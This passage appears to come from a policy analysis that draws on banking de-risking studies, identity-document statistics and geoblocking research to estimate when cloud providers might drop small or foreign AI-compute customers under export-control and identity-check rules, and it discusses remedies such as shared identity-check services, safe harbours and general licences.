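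The number of years a country had spent under US sanctions had no clear independent effect, and South Sudan and Congo gained correspondent banks despite long-standing sanctions. Banks therefore seem to have weighed risk against the available business instead of simply leaving poor or sanctioned countries. Stebunovs (2025), in *Clean Money, High Costs?*, adds that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies, where enforcement is strong, than in developing countries with weak enforcement.

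### What happened to the clients

The best evidence of harm comes from a study by Borchert and colleagues of exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. It compared firms exposed to the loss of a correspondent bank with similar firms that were not. The two groups' exports had followed similar paths before the loss, which makes it more likely that the loss caused the later difference in exports.

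IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by two of the researchers, gives results for firms whose main bank lost a correspondent. These firms' probability of continuing to export fell by 5.2 percentage points at first and by 19.8 points after four years, by which time their export revenue was 57% lower than that of similar firms. The 2023 version of the study, which compared towns instead of banks' clients, found a larger fall of 35 points after four years and a 12% loss of jobs. The size of the effect depends on the method, but both versions found that firms could not easily switch to another bank.

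*Broken Relationships*, the final version of the paper by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, found that small firms suffered most and that some firms closed. The damage was worse where the bank already had few correspondent banks. None of the four countries is poor by world standards, so firms in countries with fewer such links might have fared worse.

At the national level, the evidence is weaker. World Bank (2018) examined eight emerging economies and found no macroeconomic effect in any of them, but significant harm to particular businesses and banks. Local banks mostly coped by using fewer, more expensive correspondents. However, the column reports a later comparison of 17 European emerging markets, in which exports grew 8 percentage points more slowly in the countries with heavy withdrawals by correspondent banks.

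*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) examined countries placed on an international list of high-risk jurisdictions. These countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before, and there was little sign of an effect on trade.

Some of the lost trade may also have been criminal. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, estimates that stronger anti-money-laundering policies reduce trade between two countries by 4%, mainly in goods that criminals use to disguise payments, and raise foreign direct investment by 8%. A count of lost customers therefore overstates the harm to honest customers.

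### People without identity documents

Banks can refuse an honest person who cannot prove who they are. The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people, or one in ten, have no official proof of identity. More than half of them are children. The total was just over a billion in 2017.

Most people without proof of identity live in poorer countries. ESCAP's *World Bank publishes 2018 ID4D Global Dataset* reports that 81% of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. In low-income countries, more than 45% of women lacked proof of identity, compared with 30% of men.

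These figures are weak evidence about AI developers, because an adult with no identity documents is unlikely to be running a company that rents H100s. A lack of digital records may be a bigger obstacle. The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* counted at least 1.1 billion people without a digital record of their identity, compared with about 850 million who had no official ID. That suggests that some 250 million people had documents that a provider could not check against a database. A founder in this position could probably use a passport instead, but the 2024 proposal would require the same proof from every beneficial owner, so one investor with inadequate documents could hold up the whole account.

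### Websites that block whole countries

Some websites block visitors whose internet address suggests they are in a particular country, a practice known as geoblocking. McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues made the first large-scale measurement of it in *403 Forbidden* (2018). They requested 10,000 of the most popular websites from thousands of connections in 177 countries. To distinguish geoblocking from government censorship, they looked for the error pages that large hosting and content delivery companies display when a site's owner has chosen to block a country.

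Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia had the highest blocking rates, especially for banking and finance sites. Sanctions are an obvious explanation for Iran, Syria and Cuba. But the United States had lifted most of its sanctions on Sudan in October 2017, and its sanctions on Russia at the time targeted Crimea and particular companies, people and activities. No US law required a shop or newspaper to block ordinary visitors from Moscow. This is evidence that sites blocked more than the law required, but not necessarily that they were too cautious about sanctions, since some may have blocked Russia to keep out hackers.

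Later studies also have difficulty determining why websites block visitors. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018) found that blocking affected some regions much more than others, but its method could not distinguish legal orders from voluntary decisions. *ICLab* (2019), a study of internet censorship, found 23 websites that returned the error code for "Unavailable for Legal Reasons" to visitors across 21 countries. Many sites use a general "Forbidden" message instead, so the number blocking visitors for legal reasons was probably higher.

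*Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) tested access to websites from servers in several countries three times in May 2023. Companies that protect websites from attack appeared to be blocking access from countries that had imposed sanctions to the site of Gazprombank, a Russian bank on a US sanctions list. The researchers did not know why, and the bank itself may have requested the block to defend against foreign attacks.

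The clearest case of blocking to avoid compliance costs involved rich countries. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (Afroz, Javed and colleagues, 2018) describes websites that blocked all visitors from the European Union to avoid complying with its data protection law. The law did not require them to block anyone. An American local newspaper, for example, earned too little from European readers to justify the legal work. A company that earns almost nothing from a country's residents may therefore block them even if the country is rich.

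A cloud provider loses a sale when it refuses a developer, whereas a website loses almost nothing by turning away a reader. The comparison between them therefore fits free trials and very small accounts better than training runs.

### Applying the calculation to cloud customers

The de-risking formula gives a rough idea of which cloud customers would be at risk of being dropped under the 2024 proposal. The table assumes that the provider makes a 10% profit on each sale, spends $39 on an identity check (the Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate), and faces the maximum civil fine, not adjusted for inflation. For the largest customer, that fine is twice the value of the sale.

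| Sale | Profit before the check | Maximum fine | Probability of a fine above which the provider loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for a student's small server | $10 | $250,000 | Loses money at any probability |
| $10,000 for a short training job | $1,000 | $250,000 | 0.4% |
| $100,000 for the Dhaka start-up's run | $10,000 | $250,000 | 4% |
| $200 million for a run of 10^26 operations | $20 million | $400 million | 5% |

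The provider can afford to investigate its largest customer most thoroughly. It could not pay for a second $39 check on the student, but it could spend $100,000 on lawyers and investigators for the largest customer and still keep almost all its profit. It would also have few customers of that size to investigate.

The Dhaka start-up is in a better position than the typical client that banks dropped. A provider that followed its identification program would be unlikely to face the maximum fine for one mistake, so the real probability should be far below 4%. Customers who spend a few hundred dollars are the most like the dropped bank clients, particularly if their documents are hard to verify.

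The November 2026 rule changes the calculation for data-centre operators because they could lose their supply of American chips. An operator in Johor that rents out 1,000 H100s all year at the standard price takes in about $25 million and, at the same 10% margin, makes $2.5 million in profit. The Dhaka start-up would contribute about $10,000 of that profit. If serving the start-up carried more than a 0.4% chance of costing the operator a year's profit, the operator would do better to refuse.

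### When cloud providers might de-risk

Large-scale de-risking in cloud services would probably require all of these conditions:

- Providers fear a penalty much larger than the profit from a small customer.
- They have no cheap way to tell honest small customers from dishonest ones.
- They can use a customer's country or reseller as a quick substitute for a proper check.
- Other providers face the same penalty, so the customer has few alternatives.

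The threat to an operator's chip supply meets the first condition. Banking history suggests that how much operators fear it would depend more on enforcement than on the text of a rule. Governments had been writing laws against financial crime since the 1970s, but Borchert and colleagues find that correspondent banking became steadily more concentrated only after the 2014 fine.

The analogy with banking is weakest on the second condition. A small payment can finance a terrorist attack, so a bank cannot treat a client as safe because the sums are small. By contrast, sixteen H100s cannot train a frontier model in any useful time, and the provider knows how many chips it has rented out. A rule with a clear compute threshold for each customer would let providers use that knowledge. The 2024 proposal has no such threshold for identity checks, and the November rule's threshold would help only if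 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirms that it applies to each customer separately.

A provider could avoid checking applicants from arms-embargoed countries by rejecting them all with a simple filter, as websites do. It could also drop resellers rather than check their customers. If an American provider dropped a reseller in Accra, all the reseller's customers would lose the service at once, just as the exporters did when their local bank lost a correspondent.

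Developers may be able to switch clouds more easily than exporters can switch banks, since many can open an account directly with a foreign cloud, while an exporter usually depends on a local bank. But American companies run about two-thirds of the public cloud regions with AI chips, and the November rule also covers foreign operators that use American chips. If most of these companies adopted the same filter, a developer would have to look for a provider with Chinese chips or one with lax customer checks. Rice and von Peter warn of a similar result in banking, where people who lose access may turn to unregulated channels.

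Such a change would also be hard to detect. Researchers can see lost banking links in SWIFT data because most cross-border payments pass through that one network, but no comparable source records which customers cloud providers refuse. The 2024 proposal would require figures on unverified accounts, but these might leave out applicants who gave up before opening one.

### Remedies from banking

Regulators first tried to reassure the banks. In August 2016 the US Treasury and banking agencies published a fact sheet explaining that banks corrected, without any penalty, about 95% of the compliance failings that examiners found. The number of correspondents still fell faster in 2017 than in 2016 in six of the seven regions in the table above. The decline may have had too many other causes for reassurance to stop it, or the $8.9 billion fine may have influenced banks more than the fact sheet did.

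Banks can also share the checks. A KYC utility collects and verifies a client's documents once and makes them available to many banks. Rice and von Peter cite India's electronic system, which made it cheaper to add new customers, and Mansa, a pan-African platform launched in 2018. Smets describes Project Mandala, a trial in which software checks a payment against all the relevant rules and issues a proof that every bank in the chain can verify, so that each bank doesn't have to repeat the same checks.

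A cloud version could let a developer prove its ownership once and reuse the result with any provider. The Dhaka start-up would then not have to start again if its reseller lost its supplier halfway through a training run. But a shared service reduces only the cost of checks. If each provider remained liable for mistakes in the shared records, it would still have to weigh a possible fine against a small profit. A safe harbour for providers that relied on an approved service would address that risk, but the 2024 proposal does not include one.

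Customers who lose an account can also benefit from knowing why. Pratt (2026) notes in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that US regulators let banks give a reason as long as they do not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. Pratt wants to make the explanation compulsory. With an explanation, a developer could tell whether a cloud provider closed its account over a missing document, which it can supply, or because the provider decided to stop serving its country.

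Where the market is too small to attract banks, governments have stepped in. The Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* describes a regional effort to preserve banking links that have fallen to "unsustainably low levels". For sanctioned countries, the US Treasury has issued general licences, which permit certain services without individual applications. In September 2022 it widened one to cover more online services for people in Iran, including some cloud services. Such a licence makes it legal to serve these customers, but a company that earns little from them can still block them.
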